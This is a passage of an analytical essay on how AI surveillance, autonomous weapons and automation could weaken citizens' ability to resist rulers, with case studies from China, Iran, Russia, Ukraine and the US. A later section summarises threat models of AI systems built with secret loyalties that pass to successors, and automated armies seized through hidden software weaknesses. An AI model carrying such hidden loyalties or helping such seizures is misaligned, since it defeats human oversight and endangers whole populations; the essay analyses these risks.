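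Wealth might protect democracy because people who are already comfortable have less to gain from seizing power. An extra thousand dollars means little to a rich man, but prison or death after a failed attempt would be as bad for him as for anyone else. Rich countries also tend to have educated officials, professional officers and long experience of elections, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or one of these other factors protects democracy.

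The effect of norms is hard to separate from the state's need for willing soldiers. The South Korean commander who did not drag legislators out of their chamber had presumably been taught that officers do not do such things. Public commitment to democracy is broad but not very strict. Przeworski cited research by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik which found that very few Americans (about 6 per cent, as he remembered it) would put democratic rules ahead of every policy they cared about. He also cited work by Carles Boix and others showing that people overwhelmingly refuse to give up democracy altogether.

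Divided institutions complicate a seizure of power. Yoon faced a parliament that could legally cancel his decree and a court that could dismiss him. In a federation such as Germany or the United States, most police officers do not answer to the national government. A court ruling can also help soldiers and officials act together, as it may have done in Malawi, but only if they care about the law or expect their colleagues to follow it.

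Several of these protections work only if the government needs something that people can refuse to give it, but none requires citizens to be able to defeat the army.

### How elected leaders dismantle democracy

Soldiers rarely end democracy in rich countries now. Przeworski said that Thailand had been the only democracy to suffer a coup since about 2000. His claim holds only under a demanding definition of democracy, because soldiers also removed elected presidents in Honduras in 2009, Mali in 2012 and Niger in 2023. But he is right that the usual threat to a democracy now comes from an elected leader.

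Nord and colleagues count 44 countries where democracy was declining in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 where it was improving. At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. In the declining countries, 32 governments censored the media, the most common tactic, and 30 repressed civil society groups. The quality of elections was deteriorating in 22 countries, and freedom of expression was deteriorating in twice as many.

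The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in this ranking for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. Their score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, but they describe the scores for elections as stable "for now".

V-Dem bases many of its scores on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, who may have become more pessimistic. Przeworski calls V-Dem "a figment of the imagination" and thinks it exaggerates the crisis to attract attention. Andrew Little and Anne Meng reported in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Such measures may miss a leader who has silenced the press but not yet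 faced a close election. There is less disagreement about the United States, whose democracy Przeworski also considers "truly in danger".

He also explains why people seldom stop an elected leader early. The leader has just won, so opponents who protest in the streets appear to be rejecting the voters' decision. If they wait until the danger is obvious, he may already control the courts, the broadcasters and the police. Most of the early steps, such as retiring judges, withdrawing advertising from a newspaper or opening a tax investigation, need no violence.

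Superior force matters more once a leader loses an election. In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, showing that its candidate had won about twice as many votes as Nicolás Maduro. The authorities declared Maduro the winner without releasing detailed results. Security forces arrested around 2,000 people in the following weeks, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. He could hardly have ignored the result without those forces.

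Poland's governing party lost its majority in 2023 and Hungary's lost power in 2026, after both had spent years weakening the courts and the public media. The police and soldiers in both countries also had far more weapons than the voters, yet both governments left office. Maduro and his commanders in Venezuela had more to fear from losing office because they faced foreign criminal charges and sanctions. Poland and Hungary were members of the European Union and relied on its money and markets. The three countries differ in too many ways to say which difference was decisive, but the gap in weapons was wide in all three, so it cannot explain why only Maduro stayed.

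Superior force has not usually made the damage permanent either. Harvard Magazine reports on studies that found that most countries that slid into authoritarianism, especially in the last 30 years, later reversed course. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues list as improving, 10 were recovering from an earlier decline. In all of these countries, the leaders who had weakened democracy still relied on people to watch, arrest and, if necessary, shoot their opponents.

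## How does advanced surveillance change people's ability to resist?

Computers now do much of the monitoring that rulers used to need people to do. Facial recognition cameras, software that scans messages, and databases that combine police and travel records have made mass surveillance affordable, so governments can collect and analyse data on most of a population rather than just on chosen suspects. A government that knows who its opponents are can often stop them before they draw a crowd, so it may never have to depend on its soldiers being willing to shoot protesters.

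### Stopping a protest before it starts

People who want to resist a government first have to learn that others share their view, since few will take the risk alone. Some of them must then organise by agreeing on a time, a place and a demand. Finally, they have to gather in numbers large enough to protect one another. In Fearon's model, resistance fails when citizens cannot see how the government treats others. Surveillance gives a government ways to interfere with all three steps.

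A censor can delete the first complaint, so that its readers never discover how many people agree with it. Police can detain the organisers. In March 2015, Chinese police arrested five feminists who were planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment. Police can also stop people from travelling to a protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes a Chinese system that alerts the local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, and officers then go and stop him.

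Early police action is effective because crowds grow in stages. Suppose ten organisers could bring out 100 bold supporters, whose presence would bring out 1,000 cautious ones, who would bring out 10,000 others. Police would prevent a march of more than 11,000 people by detaining the ten organisers, and most of those people would never know they might have marched.

### Why a few arrests cost less than a massacre

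A ruler whose soldiers fire on a crowd may face sanctions, lost output, a bigger crowd the next day and quarrels among his own supporters. Xu thinks this is why stable dictatorships seldom use indiscriminate force. He cites a study of police repression in Guatemala by Christopher Sullivan, who found that the police could destroy opposition groups by repeatedly attacking their secret organising. When the police attacked open protests, the protests escalated.

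A government has to know whom to arrest. In Xu's theory, a dictator faces a few radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and many moderates, who might join them. If he cannot tell them apart, he can spend money on welfare and public services to discourage the moderates from joining. If surveillance lets him identify the radicals, it is cheaper to lock them up.

Better surveillance can make it cheaper for a government to arrest radicals than to satisfy moderates with welfare. Suppose a county has 50 radicals, an arrest costs 20,000 yuan, and enough welfare to satisfy the moderates costs 10 million. If only one arrest in 20 catches a radical, the police must make 1,000 arrests at a cost of 20 million, so welfare is cheaper. If better surveillance raises that to one in two, the police need only 100 arrests, which cost 2 million. Ordinary people then find it harder to protest, and the government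 no longer needs to placate them with welfare.

Targeted arrests also make a ruler less dependent on his army. A few detectives can arrest an activist at home, without conscripts having to confront a crowd of their neighbours. Xu expects this to reduce the risk of a military coup, which would ease the guardianship dilemma. The officials who control the files could themselves threaten the ruler, although there would be fewer of them to watch.

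### How many watchers does a state need?

The Stasi needed its huge staff partly because someone had to read the informers' reports. Software removes much of that work. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition from vans to scan more than three million faces. The software produced about 2,000 alerts, so officers had to check only about one face in 1,500. By the force's own count, ten of the alerts were false.

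Text used to be harder to monitor because keyword searches miss irony and code words. Language models can now work out what messages mean and summarise thousands of them. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users, probably in China, had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media for calls to protest.

AI has largely removed the limit on how many people a state can watch, but the state can still question or imprison only a limited number, because people have to do that work. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, a chapter by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes China's approach as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Someone still has to visit suspects in person, and software that flags more suspects can create more visits.

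### Does police AI reduce unrest?

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. After unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government larger than a county), its police and other security agencies bought more of this technology the next quarter.

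A simple comparison would make facial recognition look useless, or even as if it increased unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Unrest is more common in certain combinations of rain, thunder and other conditions, especially on days when people are also protesting elsewhere in China. They tested whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition.

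Surveillance software weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more of the software, the effect fell by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have added eight incidents added only six. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, which suggests that being able to identify people matters more than filming them. Police forces also hired fewer officers a year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

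Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no significant effect on unrest, so it seems unlikely that places that buy a lot of AI have less unrest simply because they are better governed. But the police technology was not assigned at random, and places that bought it may also have tightened control in other ways. The main estimate is also imprecise. In two of its four versions, it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

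This is fairly good evidence that police AI reduces local unrest. It is much weaker evidence about revolutions, because the incidents include demands for material aid as well as calls for new leaders. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. They also find that firms became more innovative and more likely to export after winning police contracts in restless areas. This may help other governments buy the same tools.

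### Arrests up, welfare down

Xu tested his theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels and internet cafés. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished it and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Counties with the completed system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, even though the central government paid for most of the system.

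The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Pilot counties then detained an average of about 0.1 more political prisoners a year each, or about 60 more in total. The average across all counties was 0.13 a year. The true increase is probably larger, since Xu relied on lists from human rights groups, but the small figure fits the idea that a government can control many people by detaining a few.

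Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first stage was complete. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so a shift of money to the police does not explain all of it. Xu's evidence here is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Hospital beds in the camera counties fell 2.4 per cent behind those in other counties, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not change noticeably. Xu also treats lower harvests as a sign of less government support for farmers, though harvests can fall for other reasons.

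By 2017, pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for future resistance, and his data cannot show which is right.

### What the Stasi's informers left behind

Surveillance can also weaken people's ability to resist after it ends. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied this in the former East Germany. The government in East Berlin set nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office recruited informers in its own way, so people on either side of a district border lived under the same laws with different numbers of informers around them. Lichter and colleagues used surveys from after reunification to compare counties along these borders.

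People in counties with one standard deviation more informers, an increase of somewhat more than a third of the average, trusted strangers less. Their trust was lower by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. They earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

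The border comparison makes it likely that the informers caused these differences. But the loss of trust is modest, and East Germans still organised in 1989 while the informers were at work. Cameras may also not have the same effect, because they don't involve betrayal by someone you know. Stasi informers were colleagues and friends, so anyone who suspected them had reason to distrust people in general. If digital surveillance does less damage to trust and the economy, a ruler loses less by using it.

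### When technology helps both sides

Dissidents use technology too, to find allies and publicise marches. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model in which better technology makes both organising and repression cheaper. The government chooses an effort r for preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can mobilise. The opposition chooses an effort p for organising. The government stops the opposition early with probability S(r). If it fails to do so, the opposition overthrows it with probability G(p), so that

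chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p).

When organising becomes easier, the government represses more, because early repression is more useful against a strong opposition. Heavier repression discourages the opposition from organising, because the government is more likely to stop it early. In the model, better technology therefore increases preventive repression and makes the government more likely to stop the opposition early.

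But the government isn't necessarily safer. The table below shows a simple invented case, with S(r) = r, G(p) = p and starting costs of r² for repression and p² for organising.

| Change in costs | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Chance that the opposition wins if not stopped | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Both fall by half | 50% | 50% | 25% |
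| Organising falls by half, repression by a tenth | 36% | 64% | 41% |

Dragu and Lupu argue that if technology helps the government and organisers equally, the government becomes safer. If it mostly helps organisers, the government stops more of them early but is still more likely to fall. They also argue that governments able to block some technologies and permit others are more likely to entrench themselves. China's government does this by blocking many foreign messaging services while allowing domestic ones that the police can monitor.

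The model better supports a forecast of more surveillance and detention than one of dictators whom nobody can remove. It also treats the opposition as a single group that can already act together, so it leaves out how hard it is for citizens to find one another. Surveillance may do the most harm by making that harder.

### Xinjiang, Iran and Moscow

China has taken surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes checkpoints where cameras match Uyghurs' faces to photographs that police took at compulsory "health checks". The system registers when someone reaches the edge of their neighbourhood. Some Uyghurs have to carry a phone app that alerts the police to verses from the Quran.

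The police combine such data in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to a leaked Chinese document, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The government regarded a whole people as suspect and used the software to help decide whom to intern first, so better information did not limit it to a few careful arrests. The system also needed many staff. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted around 90,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017.

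Iran's government had also invested in surveillance before the uprising that began in December 2025. In March 2025, a UN fact-finding mission reported that police and approved members of the public were using an app called Nazer to report women travelling in vehicles without a headscarf. The authorities also used drones and had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. This surveillance did not prevent the uprising. When the government cut off communications, it must also have reduced what it could learn from people's messages.

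Moscow's police have used surveillance more successfully against smaller protests. Reuters reported in 2023 that facial recognition had helped them arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the police began using metro cameras to detain known activists before they could reach a demonstration.

These cases suggest that surveillance works best against a small or isolated opposition. When anger spreads across a country within days, as it did in Iran, there are too many potential organisers to arrest in advance.

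### Police and immigration enforcement in democracies

Many of the same tools are now common in democracies. According to Tokson, hundreds of American police agencies use facial recognition, and police in New York and Chicago have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras. Immigration officers have also gained access to systems that local police bought for other reasons. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had made thousands of immigration-related searches in a national network of number plate cameras owned by a private company, Flock Safety.

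Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared Flock's network with five other systems, including Xinjiang's platform, Moscow's metro cameras and Britain's facial-recognition vans. They found some of the same weaknesses under democratic and autocratic governments, such as officials reusing administrative data for law enforcement and staff ignoring rules meant to keep a human in control. A system split among many agencies and companies could be as hard to hold to account as a central one, because each agency or company could blame another. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their comparison shows that these problems occur in democracies, but not how common they are.

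Tokson argues that AI policing weakens the checks on whoever commands the police. A sheriff or president who needs fewer officers has fewer people to win over and fewer employees who might leak evidence of abuse. A system that watches everyone will also catch almost everyone in some minor offence, such as speeding or jaywalking. Under current American law, police could then arrest nearly anybody, and could choose whom to arrest based on their politics.

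Tokson's point about selective enforcement seems the strongest, because such enforcement requires no new law and no order that an officer would recognise as illegal. His broader claim that AI policing pushes democracies towards authoritarian rule is more of a forecast, since he describes what American systems can do without measuring whether they have reduced protest or protected anyone in office. Courts and legislatures can still limit the use of these systems. Control of the American police is also divided among thousands of agencies, though that division protects citizens less if one federal agency can search everyone's data.

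### What surveillance gets wrong

Most police surveillance has nothing to do with rebellion. London's facial recognition vans led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, many of them for serious crimes, and Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese agencies also use AI to manage traffic and monitor pollution. These uses are a good reason not to treat every camera as a threat to freedom, but they are weak evidence that cameras are safe, because a government can turn a system for catching burglars into one for catching activists by changing the list of faces it searches for.

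Surveillance can also provoke resistance. In August 2019, protesters in Hong Kong pulled down "smart" lamp posts because they feared the posts would be used to spy on them. Protesters also wore masks and paid cash for train tickets to avoid being tracked. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance helped persuade Congress to restrict the collection of phone records in 2015. But the Hong Kong protesters already had other grievances, and the authorities later crushed their movement. Americans won their reform because they could still speak, sue and vote. Surveillance may also deter people less over time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that it makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

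Frightened people also hide their opinions, which is a more serious problem for rulers. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. If 70 per cent of people oppose a government but only 10 per cent dare to say so, both the government and its opponents see a loyal country. The government may then refuse reforms that could have saved it, while the opponents stay at home until some event reveals how many of them there are. More surveillance can make people hide their views more carefully, and software trained on what they write will then learn the opinions they pretend to hold.

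This is a strong reason to doubt that any ruler can predict a mass uprising. It protects organisers much less, because they have to contact and meet people, and phone records reveal those contacts and meetings whatever anyone claims to believe. Xu also points out that a government can keep most of its arrests quiet so that other people keep talking freely.

Hiding opinions offers even less protection in a free society, where people have had no reason to do it. A leader who turned against elections there would inherit years of records showing who had donated, marched and signed petitions. Something similar happened in Venezuela, where several million voters had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. In 2004 his government identified them and, as Xu recounts, distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in a searchable program called Maisanta. Their earnings later fell by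 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

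## What would autonomous weapons remove that earlier weapons left in place?

Surveillance software can identify people for a government to arrest, but other people still have to make the arrests, and to shoot if a crowd gathers anyway. With earlier weapons, those people could refuse. A modern tank needs a crew of three or four, officers to send it, and drivers to bring its fuel. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his men against the protesters, and China's leaders had to find others who would go. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, so a force of them could carry out the same order with very few people, or in the extreme case with only the person who gives it.

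Remotely controlled weapons differ from autonomous ones, although news reports often call both robots. A person steers a remotely controlled weapon and decides when it fires, so he can refuse just as a tank crew can. But a crowd will find him harder to persuade, because it can't argue with an operator in a control room miles away as residents of Beijing could with the soldiers in the street.

### Fewer people who can refuse

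Suppose a ruler has ten regiments, and each has a 20 per cent chance of obeying an order to fire on a crowd. If he needs five of them to clear the capital, the chance that enough will obey is about 3 per cent. If new weapons allow a single regiment to do the work, the chance rises to 89 per cent. It rises because he needs fewer willing soldiers, even though each regiment is as likely to refuse as before.

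The example assumes that each regiment decides independently, but real soldiers watch one another. It also assumes that the nine unwilling regiments stay in their barracks rather than defend the crowd. Still, large-scale defection has accompanied many of the successful unarmed campaigns since 1900, and such defection matters less to a ruler who needs only a tenth of his army.

Even without full autonomy, remote control reduces the number of people who have to agree if one operator can direct many weapons. It also makes the operators easier to supervise. In 2016 a reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out that the operators of riot-control robots could work in a few buildings, with digital records of everything they did. A handful of armed loyalists could then watch many unarmed operators.

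### Fewer supporters to reward

The reader was replying to a post by Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology. Roff began with a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about how leaders stay in office. In every country, some people have a say in who leads it (the selectorate), and a leader needs the support of some of them (the winning coalition). If the coalition has millions of members, as in a democracy, he cannot pay each one privately, so he provides roads, courts and other things that everyone can use. If it consists of a few hundred officers and officials, private favours are cheaper than public services.

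Autonomous weapons could further shrink the coalition a ruler depends on. Suppose a ruler collects 1,000 a year and needs 200 officers, each of whom will stay loyal if paid 4. He pays them 800 in total and keeps 200. If machines let him manage with 20 officers, he can pay each of them 10 and keep 800. The remaining officers are much better off, so they have less reason to betray him, and he has far more to spend on himself or on more machines.

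Roff argued that a leader owes a machine nothing, because it will not ask for a raise or change its mind about a policy. She thought a leader with such machines might even intimidate the remaining members of his coalition instead of rewarding them. She accepted that governments need large bureaucracies and that terror rarely works for long, but replied that every past system of terror relied on people, who are fickle and corruptible, so the failures of those systems may be a poor guide to how an automated one would fare.

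This reply is fair, but it means she had no cases with which to test her prediction. Her argument was about autocracies. In a democracy, the winning coalition consists of voters, and buying armed robots does not change the electoral law. The robots would matter if a leader decided to ignore an election and rely on a smaller coalition, because he would need far fewer people willing to join it.

### What killing costs the ruler

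A ruler who sends machines to fight does not have to explain soldiers' deaths to their families. Severini expects this to make wars more palatable, even routine. This advantage is probably smaller at home, where unarmed crowds seldom kill many members of government forces. In Iran's 2026 uprising, the killing continued despite deaths on the government's side.

Most of the other risks of repression would remain. Foreign governments could still impose sanctions after a massacre, workers could still strike, and people killed by autonomous weapons could still become martyrs.

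Robots might reduce the backlash against repression by killing fewer people. A frightened policeman may shoot to save his own life, whereas a machine can withstand thrown bricks and use tear gas. The reader who replied to Roff thought that robots could suppress protests without creating powerful symbols. If the shah's troops had dispersed the crowd in Jaleh Square without killing anyone, the revolution might have lost some of its force. Less bloodshed would be good in itself, but it would also make it easier for a state to repress its citizens.

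Autonomous weapons could also make it harder to establish who was responsible for a massacre. East Germany's leaders had to worry about being held responsible for one in 1989. An official may find it easier to program a weapon to stop anyone crossing a line than to order men to fire into a particular crowd, and he can blame the software afterwards.

### Whoever holds the controls

Soldiers obey a person they recognise as their commander, and autonomous weapons may remove that check by obeying anyone who has the right password. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe two resulting dangers. A dictator could build a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots, and would then no longer need the human supporters who can now abandon him. Or somebody else could take control of an automated army through a cyber-attack, a hidden weakness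 in its software or instructions an insider had planted. They think a company at the technological frontier might even build such an army from scratch.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe such seizures more fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could insist on AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A company's staff could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which might pass it on when they help design their successors. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way.

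Autonomous weapons would also make a coup easier to plot in secret. If a general needs 20 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, the plot stays secret only 36 per cent of the time. If two programmers could carry out the coup instead, each with the same chance of reporting it, the plot would stay secret 90 per cent of the time. A ruler who replaced his guards with machines could therefore escape the risk of being overthrown by the guards but become vulnerable to the people who write the code.

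All of this assumes governments would hand over control of weapons without an independent check on who gives the orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would leave little time to design such checks. If progress were slower, armies would be more likely to discover a hidden weakness before they relied on the machines.

### When the state no longer needs workers

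Even a government with a perfectly obedient robot army would have trouble with a general strike. The shah's soldiers could not easily force oil workers to do skilled work, and robot soldiers would have had the same difficulty. The argument therefore holds only if machines also replace the people who work and pay taxes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the control people exercise deliberately, for instance by voting, from the influence they have because institutions cannot function without them. A government must avoid antagonising its security forces too much, since they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints, and to help governments shut down unrest before it puts real pressure on them.

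Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about tax. Governments now have a reason to educate their people and keep them productive, because they tax what those people earn. If AI systems produced much of a country's output, the government could tax the profits instead and would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue.

In this account, military competition and the desire for efficiency push governments to automate, without anyone having to plan a coup. A country that keeps people in important jobs may fall behind a rival that automates them. Citizens might still vote while officials increasingly relied on AI systems for advice and for drafting and applying laws.

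The economic step is the most speculative part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that workers' share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because there is little evidence that oil undermines established democracies. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less to lose by mistreating them, but it still needs a motive.

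The people who own the machines might also restrain a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if wages shrink as a share of income, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. A government that depended on taxes from a few owners would have to keep them content. Like the army and landowners in Fearon's model, these owners could protect their own share and leave everyone else with nothing.

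### What today's weapons do by themselves

Ukraine and Russia have used robots in combat far more than any earlier armies, mostly by remote control. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit attacked a trench in the Kharkiv region with small ground vehicles, each carrying 66 pounds of explosives. A drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one vehicle blew itself up. Two Russians then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said it was the first time that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that his claim is hard to corroborate and that a pilot miles away controlled the machines.

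Such operations have become more common. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, though that figure includes supply runs and evacuations.

Aerial drones rely more on software, but usually after a person has chosen the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* explains that once an operator has marked a vehicle on his screen, the drone can keep following it and strike it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises interviews that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. With this kind of guidance, small attack drones hit their targets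 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. One or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

Soldiers can learn to use these systems in half an hour to a day. For a ruler with reluctant operators, such short training could matter as much as accuracy. If a skilled pilot refuses an order, his commander can find someone willing and train them within a day.

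Experts disagree about whether Russia or Ukraine has used a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and says that human oversight remains critical in decisions to attack. But McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that Russia's V2U drone, which first appeared in early 2025, can select and attack targets by itself after launch. Ukrainian analysts found that some V2Us from late 2025 had no equipment to communicate with an operator, so nobody could have called them off.

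Part of the disagreement is over what counts as autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, meaning a weapon that receives a goal and then plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. It adds that the V2U comes closest. A weapon can fall short of that standard and still attack without a human decision on each target. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that people also overstate autonomy, often calling machines "autonomous" when they only follow a programmed routine.

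The main differences are these:

| Kind of control | Who chooses the target? | What happens if the link fails? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator | The weapon usually stops or goes off course | Ukraine's armed ground robots |
| Automatic guidance at the end of the attack | The operator | The weapon can finish the attack | Many Ukrainian attack drones |
| Autonomous selection | Software, after people choose where to send it | The weapon can go on searching and attacking | Russia's V2U, on McAuliffe's account |

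Weapons that select their own targets are still unusual. McAuliffe says that there are no reliable numbers, but that drones with any AI guidance appear to be a small percentage of the millions Russia and Ukraine have used. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted such guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had picked the general area, and software chose where to strike.

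Police forces have mostly used remote control. In 2016, after a gunman shot dead five officers in Dallas, police steered a robot carrying explosives towards him and detonated them, killing him. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. Also in 2022, the Israeli army mounted robotic guns over a Palestinian refugee camp in the West Bank. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters, and they use AI to track targets, though the manufacturer says a person makes the decisions. They are closer to what Roff had in mind than anything at Lyptsi, but they still depend on a person who is willing to fire.

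### Can robots hold ground?

Ground robots can take a trench more easily than they can hold it. Robert Tollast of RUSI told Kottasová and colleagues that the robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Most last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, according to the Deccan Herald report, and soldiers then have to go in to hold the ground or at least change the batteries. In Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, robots broke through enemy lines to clear the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026).

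Some evidence points the other way. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a recharge every two days. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Ukraine's front line as "increasingly held by machines". Attempts to use robots in place of soldiers have also grown larger. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an all-robot attack that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

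The robots that could not hold a trench near Kharkiv were fighting an army with drones, artillery and jammers. An unarmed crowd has none of these, so such robots might be able to hold a square in a capital city, at least until citizens got drones too. A ruler facing an uprising may need to hold little more than the square, the ministries and the broadcasting centre.

Governing a whole country is harder than controlling ground. A machine gun can stop people from crossing a field, but it cannot get them to repair the power lines or tell the truth on a tax form. The forum reader who doubted that robots could secure a mine against a hostile population was making this point. Better weapons would not overcome his objection, but automated production might, because a ruler who needed only the mine could ignore or expel the people around it. The need for consent therefore protects citizens only while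 the government wants something from them besides obedience.

### Mechanics, suppliers and a small control room

Unmanned weapons can need many people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for a day, more than it needed for a flight by a piloted F-16 fighter. Many of them watched and analysed the video, which software can increasingly do. Severini expects people to withdraw from the fighting into a "tail" that maintains and improves the machines and trains people to use them.

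The people who maintain and supply autonomous weapons have less power to stop a massacre than a tank crew does. A mechanic who charges a robot's battery may not know where the robot will go. If he walks out after seeing the news, the ruler can still use the machines that are already charged. The 1989 crackdown in Beijing took about a night, whereas a shortage of batteries or spare parts might take weeks to matter. Mechanics could make a long civil war difficult for a ruler, but they would probably be too late to prevent a quick seizure of power.

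Suppliers have a similar problem. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a legal dispute with the US Department of War over the use of its AI in autonomous weapons. According to Severini, the military kept using the company's Claude model anyway during its strikes on Iran. A supplier has more influence if its service has to work every day. Severini also reports that SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the Iran war over the price of the service that controlled unmanned weapons, and that the cost of each drone doubled. Automated factories and repair shops would reduce the mechanics' influence, and a government that made its own software and chips would no longer need to bargain with suppliers.

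The few people who control autonomous weapons could still disagree with each other. In South Korea in 2024, soldiers moved slowly at the National Assembly while its members voted to end martial law. If machines had surrounded the building, the outcome might have depended on whether the few people with access to the command system accepted the vote. Any of them might have refused, leaked the plan or switched the machines off, and each would have mattered more than an ordinary soldier does because there would have been so few of them.

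Better technology does not make rivals trust each other, so this objection should last longer than the one about batteries. But it gives citizens only limited comfort, because a split among five people may save a free society if one of them believes in it, or may only decide which of them will rule. The group could also shrink to one person, although he would still grow old and have to leave the controls to somebody.

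### Machines that do not follow orders

The argument so far assumes that machines obey perfectly. Zinkevych, whose job is commanding robots, doubts that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield, because no one can be sure they will tell friend from foe. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* likewise warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could err and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

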